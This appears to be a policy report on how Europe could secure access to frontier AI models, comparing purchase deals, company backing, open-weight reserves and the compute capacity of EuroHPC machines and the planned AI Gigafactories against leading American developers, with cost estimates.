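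Buying access on this scale is expensive. In trend.at's *Experten mit Strategie für Erfolg Europas im KI-Wettbewerb* (2026), Schnitzer says that Europe needs another 45 gigawatts of power for data centres by 2030, at a cost of about €1.3 trillion. That is more than the estimate for a European frontier project, but private companies would pay for most of it and expect to earn the money back. Schnitzer describes the €1.3 trillion as the cost of not depending on foreign powers for this infrastructure, but adds that European companies can't afford it alone and that the EU must attract foreign investors. An American-owned data centre in Spain makes Europe less dependent than one in Texas, but how much less depends almost entirely on the contract.

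The data centres would also strain the public electricity supply. Kapoor (2026), in *Europe’s AI Revolution Runs on Public Infrastructure*, describes a planned German data centre that will use as much electricity as 600,000 households and employ around 120 people. Running 45 gigawatts of data centres continuously would take roughly 15% of the electricity the EU uses today. Grid connections are already scarce, so the data centres would compete for them with housing, factories and Mistral. Kapoor wants developers to help pay for grid expansion and add renewable generation. Those conditions are reasonable, but a government that insists on them has less room to demand access to models as well.

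#### Where the model runs

Hosting a model in a European data centre doesn't by itself stop its American owner from changing the model, raising the price or switching the service off. Hosting protects the customer much better if a European operator holds a working copy of the weights and has the right to keep running it after a dispute.

Frontier companies will be very reluctant to agree, because anyone who stole the weights would have the model. Strong security is therefore a precondition for the deal. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness* recommends starting work now on a high-security European data centre, because building one takes years. RAND, the American research organisation, has also advised the Commission to invest in securing data centres for strategic use.

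The company's own government might object as well. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration withdrew it before companies had to comply, but it could write another.

### Chip machines and market size

Europe's best-known source of leverage is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light of a very short wavelength to print the finest patterns on silicon. Every maker of the most advanced AI chips needs these machines, so every frontier laboratory depends on ASML indirectly. The strategy proposes that an alliance of willing member states use this and similar sources of leverage. RAND calls a similar idea "strategic indispensability", in which Europe would build infrastructure that others need and use it to negotiate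 continued access, instead of trying to own every layer of the technology.

The threat is hard to use. If the Netherlands stopped exporting EUV machines, chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea would suffer first. American laboratories would feel the shortage only later, because existing machines would keep working for a while, whereas a supplier can cut off access to a model in an afternoon. ASML's machines also contain American parts, which gives Washington a way to retaliate, and Europe needs the chips as much as anyone. Centre for Future Generations' *The geopolitics of AGI* concludes that Europe has this leverage in theory but that geopolitical sensitivities limit it in practice. ASML is probably more useful as a general reason for other countries to treat Europe well than as a threat in a dispute over a model.

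The size of the European market has a similar weakness as leverage. The EU could require companies to treat European customers well if they want to sell to its 450 million people, which works when a company needs those customers. But AI companies cannot build data centres fast enough to meet demand, and a company already turning buyers away loses little if some of them are European. The EU would have more leverage if computing power became plentiful.

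Joint buying would at least stop member states from bidding against one another. The Commission says it will explore this, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. International Center for Law & Economics' *AI and the European Union’s Digital-Sovereignty Trap* (2026) also recommends combining European demand, but around capable providers located in the EU. It opposes excluding any provider because of its nationality, and argues that Europe should strengthen its position inside the Western system of technology controls, since no other source of frontier computing exists. Tony Blair Institute's *Europe in the Age of AI* says that "true sovereignty is not about ownership, but about leverage and choice". (The institute's largest donor is Larry Ellison, whose company Oracle rents out AI data centres.)

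### Cut-offs and restricted releases

In 2026 Europeans lost or lacked access to the best models twice, for different reasons.

In April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities, only to selected organisations so that they could fix their software before attackers had anything similar. Nič writes that American partners came first, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was promised access only after months of negotiation. Anthropic had a sensible reason to restrict the model, but European banks and power companies run much of the same software and faced the same future attackers. An access contract that covered restricted releases would have helped.

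On 12 June the American government used its national security powers to make Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. European AI Forum, an industry group, noted that the order covered even foreigners living in the United States. It also covered Canadians, regardless of Canada's relations with Washington. Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, presumably because it couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign.

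A contract promising Europeans the same access as Americans would not have helped in June, because Anthropic's American customers didn't have the models either. A stricter contract might have entitled the EU to compensation, but no European penalty would make an American company disobey an American national security order. The weakness of "compute for access" is that governments can make it illegal for companies to keep their promises. A treaty with the United States would address this more directly, although a later president could withdraw from it.

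Washington lifted the restriction, and the Commission published a plan on AI and cybersecurity on 7 July. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *European Commission Announces New Action Plan to Confront Cybersecurity Challenges*, member states had been pressing for a strategy since the Mythos launch. The Record describes a "Blueprint" that will set criteria for which EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and researchers should get access to such models. It will also include measures for when a supplier or a foreign government withdraws access, which are the important part because the criteria are useless if there is no access to share.

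Companies may also never release their strongest models. A developer might judge a model too dangerous to sell, or earn more by using it to design the next one. A contract promising "the same access as customers at home" would then give the buyer no access to that model. A better contract would let trusted European officials test any model above a certain level of ability, whether or not it was for sale. A company would have little commercial reason to accept that clause, and might not be free to accept it.

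#### Who would keep the profits

Cristina Caffarra, a competition economist, thinks that Europe would lose even if it kept access to the models. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks two similar proposals, a scenario called *Europe 2031* and an essay by Anton Leicht, but much of her argument applies to the strategy too. Leicht wants American laboratories to supply the models and European manufacturers to supply data and expertise. In Caffarra's view, this would leave Europe with "more dependency, moved down a level from the cloud into the factory". Once a factory's processes depended on somebody else's model, she argues, the company that controls the model and the computers would capture the value, as happened with cloud services.

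If a German maker of machine tools builds an American model into all its products, the supplier can raise its price each year to just below what switching would cost, and it may learn enough from the maker's data to help a competitor. According to Caffarra, Leicht replies that each side would need the other. That may be true when they sign, but ten years later the manufacturer will find it very hard to switch models, while the supplier will have many other customers.

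This argument is partly convincing, and buyers should insist on being able to switch. But Caffarra wants Europe to build its own computing and the technology on top of it, which would take years and a great deal of money. In the meantime, a manufacturer that refused American models would have to compete with others that used them. CFG has similar worries about data theft and poor terms, but it wants like-minded countries to pool their resources for a frontier laboratory.

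### Backing companies

Governments could instead spend the money on companies that already train models. These companies can hire and fire quickly, and they attract private capital that a ministry couldn't. In September 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. *Mistral lève 3 milliards d'euros pour imposer l'IA souveraine* (Baba Aissa, 2026) describes this as the largest fundraising ever by a European technology company. By comparison, EFAI's private partners have promised €800 million over five years.

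Mistral is also planning far more computing power than any European public laboratory will have. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, reported in August that five organisations had bought several years of capacity in advance: ASML, the travel technology company Amadeus, the consultancy Capgemini, the shipping company CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state-owned financial institution. The planned gigawatt could run about 700,000 H100 chips, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and other equipment. That is about 60 times the equivalent of EFAI's planned computing time.

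At the rate implied by Schnitzer's figures, a gigawatt costs about €29 billion, nearly ten times what Mistral raised in September. Selling capacity in advance helps Mistral borrow, because lenders prefer to finance a data centre that already has customers. But those customers will want to use the capacity they bought, so Mistral could train on only part of the gigawatt. A public body can support a company by buying capacity, as Caisse des Dépôts did, instead of giving it a grant, and it can refuse to pay if the capacity never arrives.

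Mistral's models are not at the frontier, and its Large 4 trails several open Chinese models. European model developers together earn less than 2% of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to Nič, so they have far less income to spend on the next model. Besides asking governments for money, Mistral proposes in *European AI* an "AI Blue Card", a fast-track visa for researchers, engineers, entrepreneurs and their families. The visa would cost little and would help public laboratories as much as companies.

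#### The pledges made in Paris

The French president, Emmanuel Macron, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, hosted a summit of European technology companies on 2 December 2026, the day EFAI launched. Élysée's *Sommet des Tech Creators* (2026) names the eight companies at its centre as Airbus, ASML, BMW, Ericsson, Mistral, Nokia, SAP and Siemens. Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* lists what they promised:

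- Mistral and ASML will develop computing capacity in Europe for advanced AI models.
- BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML will create large centres to design chips for cars, aircraft and robots.
- BMW, Siemens and Mistral will develop models for vehicle design, testing and safety simulations.
- Airbus and Mistral will use AI to work on a new generation of low-emission aircraft.

Another 80 companies presented around 30 projects worth more than €3 billion in total, or about €100 million per project. The Commission is also working on a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund that could invest in such companies.

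Of these pledges, only the Mistral–ASML project bears directly on general-purpose frontier models, although Macron said at the close that Europe could win the race with the United States and China. Europe has the engineering data to train a model that simulates car crashes well, and such a model would be valuable to BMW, but it wouldn't replace Claude or GPT. The French presidency, one of the hosts, estimates that the eight companies' projects could add up to €150 billion a year to Europe's GDP by 2030–2035. That figure is the upper end of a forecast, and the actual gain could be much smaller.

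Germany's SPRIND contest uses public money earlier, to find new companies. Its first two years would cost at most €250 million, after which the remaining companies would each seek up to €1 billion. *Digitalministerium hofft langfristig auf europäische KI-Modelle* (2026) reported in July that the German government hopes European models will become established in the long term. The contest is a fairly cheap way to act on that hope, but the investors who provided the later funding would have a large say in what the companies did.

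#### If the company is sold

In 2014, long before most governments thought about AI sovereignty, Google bought DeepMind, a London company that became a frontier laboratory. DeepMind's researchers stayed in London and Britain gained a lot from that, but the British government has no special claim on Google's models.

Mistral is valued at about a quarter of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annual revenue, so a large American company could easily afford to buy it. France could block a sale under its foreign investment rules, but would find it harder to stop Mistral's researchers from leaving. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, an American AI start-up, and paid to license its models without buying the company.

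A company can also stay European but stop trying to build frontier models. Aleph Alpha was once Germany's main hope for a national language model, but in 2024 it shifted from building large models to helping customers use AI. That was a reasonable business decision, but it didn't help a government that wanted a German frontier model.

Governments can ask for protection in return for their support. They could require a company to publish its weights or to deposit a copy that a public body may run if the company is sold, or take a share that lets them veto a foreign owner. Each condition makes the company less attractive to other investors, so governments would have to pay more for the same result. Such terms are easiest to get while a company needs the money, and Mistral, with €3 billion of new capital, needs it less than most.

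### Open-weight models as a reserve

If Europe lost the access it buys and the companies it backs failed, it could still use the open-weight models it has already downloaded. These look adequate for drafting letters, summarising documents and most programming, since the best open-weight models are only some months behind the leaders.

But the reserve depends on new releases, and most of the best come from China. *Europe Needs An AI Strategy*, by Kilo, a company that sells AI programming tools, cites a Reuters report of 7 July that China's commerce ministry had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai restricting overseas access to the most advanced models. The restrictions might cover open models as well as closed ones, possibly starting with future releases. Moonshot still published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in November, four months after the report. If Chinese releases stopped, a stored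 model that was three months behind would be fifteen months behind after a year. Europeans could improve it with further training. Mistral and Amazon also publish weights, but their latest models are weaker than Kimi.

The European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* cites experts who call non-frontier models "an imperfect substitute". The gap matters most in cybersecurity, where defenders need to find flaws before attackers do. A power company loses very little if it translates its manuals six months late, but if it finds the holes in its software six months late, criminals with a better model could break in first.

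## How much computing power is needed and how much there is

Europe already has public computers powerful enough to train a good open-weight model of early 2026 if one team had a whole machine for a few months, but teams almost never do. Each programme's prospects therefore depend on both how many chips exist and how many one team can use at once.

### From chips to a trained model

As a rule of thumb, training compute is 6 × active parameters × tokens, because training takes about six operations per active parameter for each token. Two of these process the token, by multiplying the parameter by a number and adding the result to a running total. Working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

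A second formula gives the compute that a machine delivers:

FLOP delivered = chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × share of peak achieved

An Nvidia H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP a second in the 16-bit arithmetic that developers commonly use for training. It never reaches this in a real run, because it spends some of its time waiting for data from its own memory or from other chips. A well-run job on a large cluster gets about 40% of peak, so one GPU-hour delivers:

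3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

Meta published enough about Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from July 2024, to check both formulas. The model uses all 405 billion parameters for every token, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so training needed about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported using about 31 million H100-hours, which would have delivered 4.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak. The actual figure was nearer 35% of peak, presumably because breakdowns and restarts took up some of the time. An error of about 15% hardly matters here, because the gap in computing power between the programmes and the leading companies is much larger.

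Developers can also train faster than these figures suggest by using 8-bit arithmetic for much of a training run. An H100 performs 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, but using it without harming the model takes skill.

### How much the leaders use

Epoch AI's highest training compute estimate for a single model is 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, for GPT-6 Astra. This is nearly twice its figure for Grok 4 but lower than the trend would suggest. Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows by a factor of four to six each year. At a factor of five, it would have risen from Grok 4's level in July 2025 to 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either the largest training runs have grown more slowly recently, or some are missing from the public record.

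The estimates are rough because the companies disclose little. To find models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, for instance, Epoch AI searched for those that scored at least as well as models known to have passed that mark. Scores help identify candidates but are a poor guide to exact compute, because a developer with better methods can reach the same score with much less. The figure for GPT-6 Astra could plausibly be off by a factor of two or three.

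Large training runs are also becoming common. The first model above 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok 3 in February 2025, and Epoch AI projected about 30 such models by early 2027. A European laboratory that passed 10²⁶ FLOP next year would join a fairly large group.

Developers' total computing capacity is easier to estimate than the size of any one training run, because data centres use a lot of electricity and companies sometimes disclose how much. OpenAI has reported about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts such figures into H100 equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power as a developer's mix of chips. Its median estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's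 laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI.

Some of these estimates have wide ranges. Google DeepMind's runs from 1 million to 2.5 million because Google has many other uses for its chips and outsiders can only guess how it divides them. But even the low end of SpaceXAI's range, 551,000, is more than twenty times the size of Europe's largest public machine.

The totals have grown since. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Broadcom shipped Google-designed TPU chips with the computing power of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

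### Europe's public machines

EuroHPC has 19 AI Factories in 16 countries, which EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026) describes as a €2.6 billion investment. Thirteen smaller "antennas" give start-ups and small firms elsewhere access to the factories. Most of the AI Factories' customers want to adapt a model or test a product, and a few dozen chips are plenty for that.

The largest machine in the network is JUPITER, at Jülich in western Germany. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), the official document for the planned gigafactories, puts its capacity at around 24,000 H100 equivalents. If JUPITER ran one job for 90 days, it would deliver about 7.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is twice the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and about thirteen times the estimate for Kimi K2.5, the Chinese model that came close to GPT-5's score in January 2026.

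Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100 in training. It would deliver 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, or three times the estimate for Kimi K2.5. (Canada's planned public supercomputer would fall between Isambard-AI and JUPITER.)

A European team with that much compute could not necessarily produce Kimi K2.5. Moonshot had years of practice and had presumably used a lot of compute on failed attempts. Europe lacks the hardware to match the leaders, but it goes too far to say that it lacks the hardware for anything competitive. So far, it has not given one team the use of the hardware it has.

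#### EUROPA's 2.5%

EUROPA's prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for a year. To convert this into FLOP, we assume that EuroHPC's machines add up to 40,000 H100 equivalents. This is roughly the total for JUPITER and the AI chips in Finland's LUMI, Italy's Leonardo and Spain's MareNostrum 5, converted by peak speed. It leaves out the new French machine Alice Recoque and the newest AI Factory systems.

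On that assumption, EUROPA has the equivalent of 1,000 H100s for a year, which is 8.8 million GPU-hours or about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Whether this is enough for a 400-billion-parameter model depends almost entirely on the design.

A dense model uses every parameter to process every token. Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, took three times EUROPA's one-year allocation of computing power to train. With that allocation, EUROPA could train a dense model of 400 billion parameters on only about 5 trillion tokens, or 13 per parameter. This would be too little data for a model of that size, since DeepMind's 2022 results suggested about 20 tokens per parameter and Meta used 39 for Llama.

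A mixture-of-experts model takes far less computing power to train than a dense model of the same size. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and reported using 2.8 million GPU hours on H800s, a version of the H100 made for China. EUROPA's allocation would be enough for three such runs.

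Other open models are even sparser. According to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *My picture of the present in AI*, most have around one active parameter in 20, and Kimi K2 has about one in 30. At one in 20, a 400-billion-parameter model would have 20 billion active parameters. Training it on 15 trillion tokens would take 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventh of the allocation.

So Sharka is right that EUROPA can train the model it has promised, provided it chooses a sparse design, as the competition's rules encourage. It would have compute left for experiments, and a good deal more if the newest machines doubled EuroHPC's total. But by 2027 a model on the scale of DeepSeek-V3 would be more than two years behind in size. Another commenter on the same post guesses that Anthropic's Mythos uses perhaps 800 billion parameters for each token, which would be more than EUROPA's whole model is likely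 to have.

#### EFAI's 100 million hours

Élysée gives EFAI's planned allocation in GPU-hours without naming the chip. If the chips are H100s running at 40% of peak, the calculation for one year is:

100 million × 1.4 × 10¹⁸ ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP

If the promised chips were Nvidia A100s, the older type on which Leonardo's chips are based, total compute would fall to about 4.5 × 10²⁵. If they were the newer B200s, it would rise to about 3.2 × 10²⁶. Because the states could keep their promise with either type, the compute they deliver could vary by a factor of about seven, so EFAI's managers should ask for H100 equivalents in the contract.

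With 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year, EFAI could train nearly four models on the scale of Llama 3.1 405B annually. It couldn't match GPT-6 Astra, whose estimated training compute is more than six times EFAI's annual total. EFAI's hours over all five years come to about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than that one run.

### What the gigafactories would add

EuroHPC published the call for AI Gigafactories on 30 July 2026. It is the EU's attempt to get computing sites roughly as large as those the leading companies used a couple of years ago. The tender has two lots, one for medium sites and one for large ones. Each site opens with fewer chips and expands later.

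| | Lot 1 (medium) | Lot 2 (large) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of sites | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum H100 equivalents at opening | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum after expansion | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| EU money per site, first phase | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per site, second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Power for computing after expansion | 120 MW | 150 MW |

National governments must at least match the EU's funding. The news agency Agence Europe lists Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal and Spain as the countries taking part in the lot for large sites. France, where EFAI launched and Mistral is based, is not among them.

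Many press reports, such as Tom's Hardware's *EU plans $30 billion investment in gigawatt AI data centers*, state that every site will have 100,000 chips. The figure probably comes from an early draft in which EuroHPC JU described "beyond 100 000 advanced AI processors" at each gigafactory. Under the tender that replaced this draft, only three of the seven sites have to reach 100,000, and none has to open with more than 40,000.

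The seven sites together would have at least 220,000 H100 equivalents at opening and 600,000 after expansion, about as many as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American-owned developers, was using at the end of 2025. Bidders may install more than the minimum, but they get no extra EU money for doing so. The power requirement still suggests that some will. OpenAI's figures work out at about 1.1 kilowatts per H100 equivalent, and at that rate a 150-megawatt site could run nearly 140,000.

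Only the first phase is firm. The larger sums depend on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which the member states have yet to settle. The EU has committed only about €1 billion so far (Stan, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, 2026). Even in the first phase, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) moved the deadline for medium sites to February 2027 so that governments could finish their budgets.

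#### A whole gigafactory for 90 days

Suppose that a large site has finished expanding and gives all its chips to one training run for 90 days, again at 40% of peak:

100,000 × 7.8 million seconds × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is a third of the estimated training compute for GPT-6 Astra and eight times what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. A run of that size would have been frontier-scale in early 2025, but by 2026 standards it would be a good run for a developer behind the frontier.

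Longer training runs would help, and they account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But a team fixes most of a model's design when the run starts, and methods keep improving during the run. If better methods halve the compute needed every eight months, others could match the model with less than half the compute by the end of a nine-month run.

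The table compares the machines and allocations using the same assumptions. The last column gives the time each would need, if used for nothing else, to reach the 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP estimated for GPT-6 Astra.

| | H100 equivalents | FLOP in 90 days | Time to match GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROPA's share of EuroHPC (assumed) | 1,000 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 75 years |
| Isambard-AI | 5,400 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 14 years |
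| EFAI's planned hours | 11,400 | 3.5 × 10²⁵ | 6.5 years |
| JUPITER | 24,000 | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 3 years |
| Large gigafactory at opening | 40,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 22 months |
| Large gigafactory after expansion | 100,000 | 3.1 × 10²⁶ | 9 months |
| OpenAI in December 2025 | 1,740,000 | 5.4 × 10²⁷ | 16 days |

The expanded gigafactory would need three months for the training run if the estimate for GPT-6 Astra is three times too high, and more than two years if it is three times too low. In the second case, most of the site's chips would be out of date before the run finished.

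#### What the public is buying

The example is generous, because no public laboratory will own a gigafactory. A consortium led by private companies will build and run each site, which EuroHPC estimates will cost €4–5 billion or more. The EU and the member states will commit in advance to buying computing time for five years. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) calls them an "anchor customer", and Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the arrangement as guaranteed demand.

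EuroHPC limits the EU's purchases to 17% of what a site spends on computing equipment. With matching national money, public funding covers at most about a third of the equipment cost. In its answers to member states, EuroHPC explains that it gets a percentage of the site's capacity in return.

The public's share of the computing capacity depends on the price per GPU-hour. In the first phase, the EU and the member states will spend €2 billion across the seven sites, or €400 million a year. At €2 an hour, this buys 200 million GPU-hours a year, equivalent to about 23,000 H100s running continuously, or a tenth of the minimum capacity. EuroHPC expects a large discount in return for its long commitment. If the price were €1 an hour, the public would get a fifth.

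Some of this time isn't meant for training. The tender divides the first purchases between time for developing models and ready-made services, such as access to an already trained model. The services take half the time at medium sites and 40% at large ones. This split is reasonable for a town council that wants to summarise planning applications, but it leaves a public laboratory less time to develop models.

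Public spending at a large site after expansion could reach €2 billion over five years. At €2 an hour, this would also buy about 200 million GPU-hours a year, but the 90-day run in the example needs 216 million. A public laboratory could therefore do this run only if every other public user gave up a full year's share and every private customer stopped using the site for three months.

For exceptionally heavy jobs, such as training a large model, the tender requires the operator to provide the public's computing time in "a single, undivided allocation", but only on a best-efforts basis, as far as possible and by mutual agreement. An operator could therefore meet this requirement without providing such an allocation if paying customers had already booked the other chips.

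### Why shared hours don't add up to a cluster

One hundred chips running for 10,000 hours use the same number of GPU-hours as 10,000 chips running for 100 hours, but the first job takes more than a year and the second about four days. Public programmes usually announce their computing time in GPU-hours, which doesn't show this difference.

In each step of a training run, every chip works through its own portion of text and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results and update the model before starting the next step, so they all have to wait for the slowest one. If one breaks, the whole run usually stops and restarts from the last saved copy. Meta used about 16,000 H100s to train Llama 3.1 405B and reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. A team training at this scale needs on-site engineers who can replace parts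 at night, spare chips ready to take over, and a reservation for the computer that lasts for months.

Supercomputing centres often limit a job to about a day so that researchers in other fields, such as climate science and chemistry, can also use the machines. A team training a model can save it at the end of each job and continue later, but it loses time in the queue, and the number of chips available may change from week to week.

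EFAI would have this problem on a large scale. To use a year's chip-hours in one 90-day run, it would need 46,000 chips at once, nearly twice as many as JUPITER has. If the seven founding states instead provided equal shares throughout the year, EFAI would have about 1,600 chips in each country. Each share would deliver about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a sparse model larger than DeepSeek-V3, but combining the seven shares is difficult.

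If EFAI tried to train a dense model of 400 billion parameters across all seven sites, each update would be 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. Sending it over a connection of 100 gigabits a second would take about 64 seconds. By the two formulas, Meta's cluster needed about six seconds to compute a step. Chips that waited for a full exchange after every step of that length would be idle most of the time. The machines also need different software, because some use Nvidia chips and others use AMD chips.

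*DiLoCo* (2023), by Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind, describes a partial way round this. Eight groups of chips trained separately for hundreds of steps before combining their results. They communicated 500 times less than in ordinary training and produced an equally good model, but the models tested were small, with at most 400 million parameters. If the method works as well for models a thousand times larger, it would help EFAI more than almost anyone else, since the leading companies can put their chips in one place. EFAI could make it one of its first research projects.

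### Experiments and serving

The compute used in a final training run is only part of what a developer needs. Epoch AI estimates from reported figures that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training and half to serving users. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final runs, and other laboratories show the same pattern.

Companies spend so much on experiments because a mistake in a large training run is very expensive. In *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic describes experiments as a way to be sure of the method before committing to a long run. The article's example of what can go wrong is Grok 4. Its developer pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, yet testers didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some people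 suspect that it lacked improvements in method that other laboratories had found.

If EFAI put a quarter of its yearly hours into one final run and the rest into experiments, the run would use 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a little less than Llama 3.1 405B used. A new laboratory that wants to try unfamiliar designs will probably need to experiment more than an established one. It can avoid some of these experiments by reading published research, and Chinese developers often describe their methods in useful detail.

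The computing power needed to serve a model depends on how many people use it and for what. Producing one token takes about 2 FLOP for each active parameter. A public model with 40 billion active parameters and 10 million users (about one European in 45), each using 10,000 tokens a day, would therefore need 8 × 10²¹ FLOP a day. Chips usually reach a lower share of their peak speed when serving than when training. At an assumed 10% of peak speed, the service would need about 930 H100s if demand were even throughout the day, and perhaps two or three times as many to cope with busy hours.

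That is affordable. But an AI agent that works on a task for hours can easily use a hundred times as many tokens as someone asking questions. If all 10 million people had such agents, the service would need 93,000 H100s, almost a whole gigafactory after expansion. A public programme could avoid this by publishing the weights and letting ministries and companies run the model themselves, which is part of Domyn's approach. They would still need chips, though, mostly from the same limited supply.

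### American chips

American companies designed nearly all of this hardware. JUPITER, Leonardo and Isambard-AI use Nvidia chips, and LUMI uses AMD's. The gigafactories will also rely mostly on American designs at first. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure supplies, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform.

EuroHPC's preliminary slides from June include a contract term that would require operators of sites that buy American processors to ensure compliance with any US restrictions on how the chips are used. Operators could not move the chips elsewhere without permission from EuroHPC and the governments that buy the computing time. The United States could therefore influence who uses a European gigafactory and for what.

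Relying on foreign chips is a milder form of dependence than renting a foreign model. In June 2026 Europeans lost two models almost at once, whereas chips already installed in Germany would generally keep working after a dispute. Their owner would lose spare parts, software updates and the next generation of chips. Without that next generation, a laboratory trying to stay near the frontier would fall out of the race within a couple of years.

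The European Commission hopes that steady demand from the gigafactories will encourage European companies to design AI processors and, "in due course", make them. For the second phase, the tender merely encourages bidders to consider European chips if they are good enough. Its terms on software are firmer, with each site expected to run a European-controlled set of programs within four years of opening. Starting with software makes sense because it is much easier to replace than chips.

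The tender does more to keep sites under EU control than to reserve their computing capacity for European use. A company under EU control has to coordinate each consortium, and the main systems must stay under EU law. But large American cloud companies may be customers, and EuroHPC exempts the computing services they sell from some of those conditions. Their early revenue could make a site possible, and they could also take most of the chips that the public sector hasn't reserved. A gigafactory might then spend much of its time running American models for European offices.

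### The price of electricity

Europe's expensive electricity adds only a little over a tenth to the cost of computing, and less in France or Scandinavia. A large gigafactory running at 150 megawatts uses about 1.3 billion kilowatt-hours a year. That costs about €200 million at €0.15 per kilowatt-hour, a plausible European price, and €80 million at €0.06, a plausible American one. The difference of €120 million a year is small compared with the €900 million in value that a €4.5 billion site loses annually if it lasts five years.

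Getting the power at all is harder. The seven sites would need 930 megawatts after expansion, about half of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Grid connections are scarce, and each site must have enough power for its first chips within 18 months of signing its contract. A bidder with a working connection is therefore more likely to open on time than one with cheaper electricity but no connection.

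## What it would cost to reach the frontier and stay there

At US$2 per GPU-hour, renting the chips for a training run on the scale of GPT-6 Astra would cost about US$1.3 billion. Germany or France could afford that. But a laboratory needs far more than one training run, and a year later it would have to pay for a bigger one.

### One training run and a whole laboratory

The US$1.3 billion estimate is based on about 670 million GPU-hours, which we get by dividing Epoch AI's estimate of 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP by the 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP that an H100 delivers in an hour. The compute estimate could be wrong by a factor of two or three, so the true cost could be between US$0.4 billion and US$4 billion. The same method gives about US$8 million for Kimi K2.5.

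In its technical report of December 2024, DeepSeek put the cost of training DeepSeek-V3 at US$5.6 million. Much of the press mistook this for the full cost of making the model, although DeepSeek had stated that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments. A month later, SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, estimated that the company's servers had cost about US$1.6 billion.

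The leading companies also spend much more on research than on their final runs. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent about US$9.7 billion in total in 2025, including US$4.1 billion on training models. Grok 4, the largest known run of that year, would have cost about US$0.7 billion at US$2 an hour, so most of Anthropic's training money probably went on experiments, smaller models and failed runs. OpenAI spent about US$7 billion on compute in 2024, including US$5 billion for research and development, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of another Epoch AI estimate.

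Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. The figures below are in billions of US dollars. They come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), the research firm Sacra, and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You). The third row is total operating costs minus compute.

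| | First half of 2026 | Third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 8.9 | nearly 10 |
| Staff, sales and everything else | 8.0 | about 7.5 |
| Operating loss | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter was equivalent to nearly US$40 billion a year, up from US$433 million in 2023. Its spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (You). Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about US$50 billion on compute in 2026.

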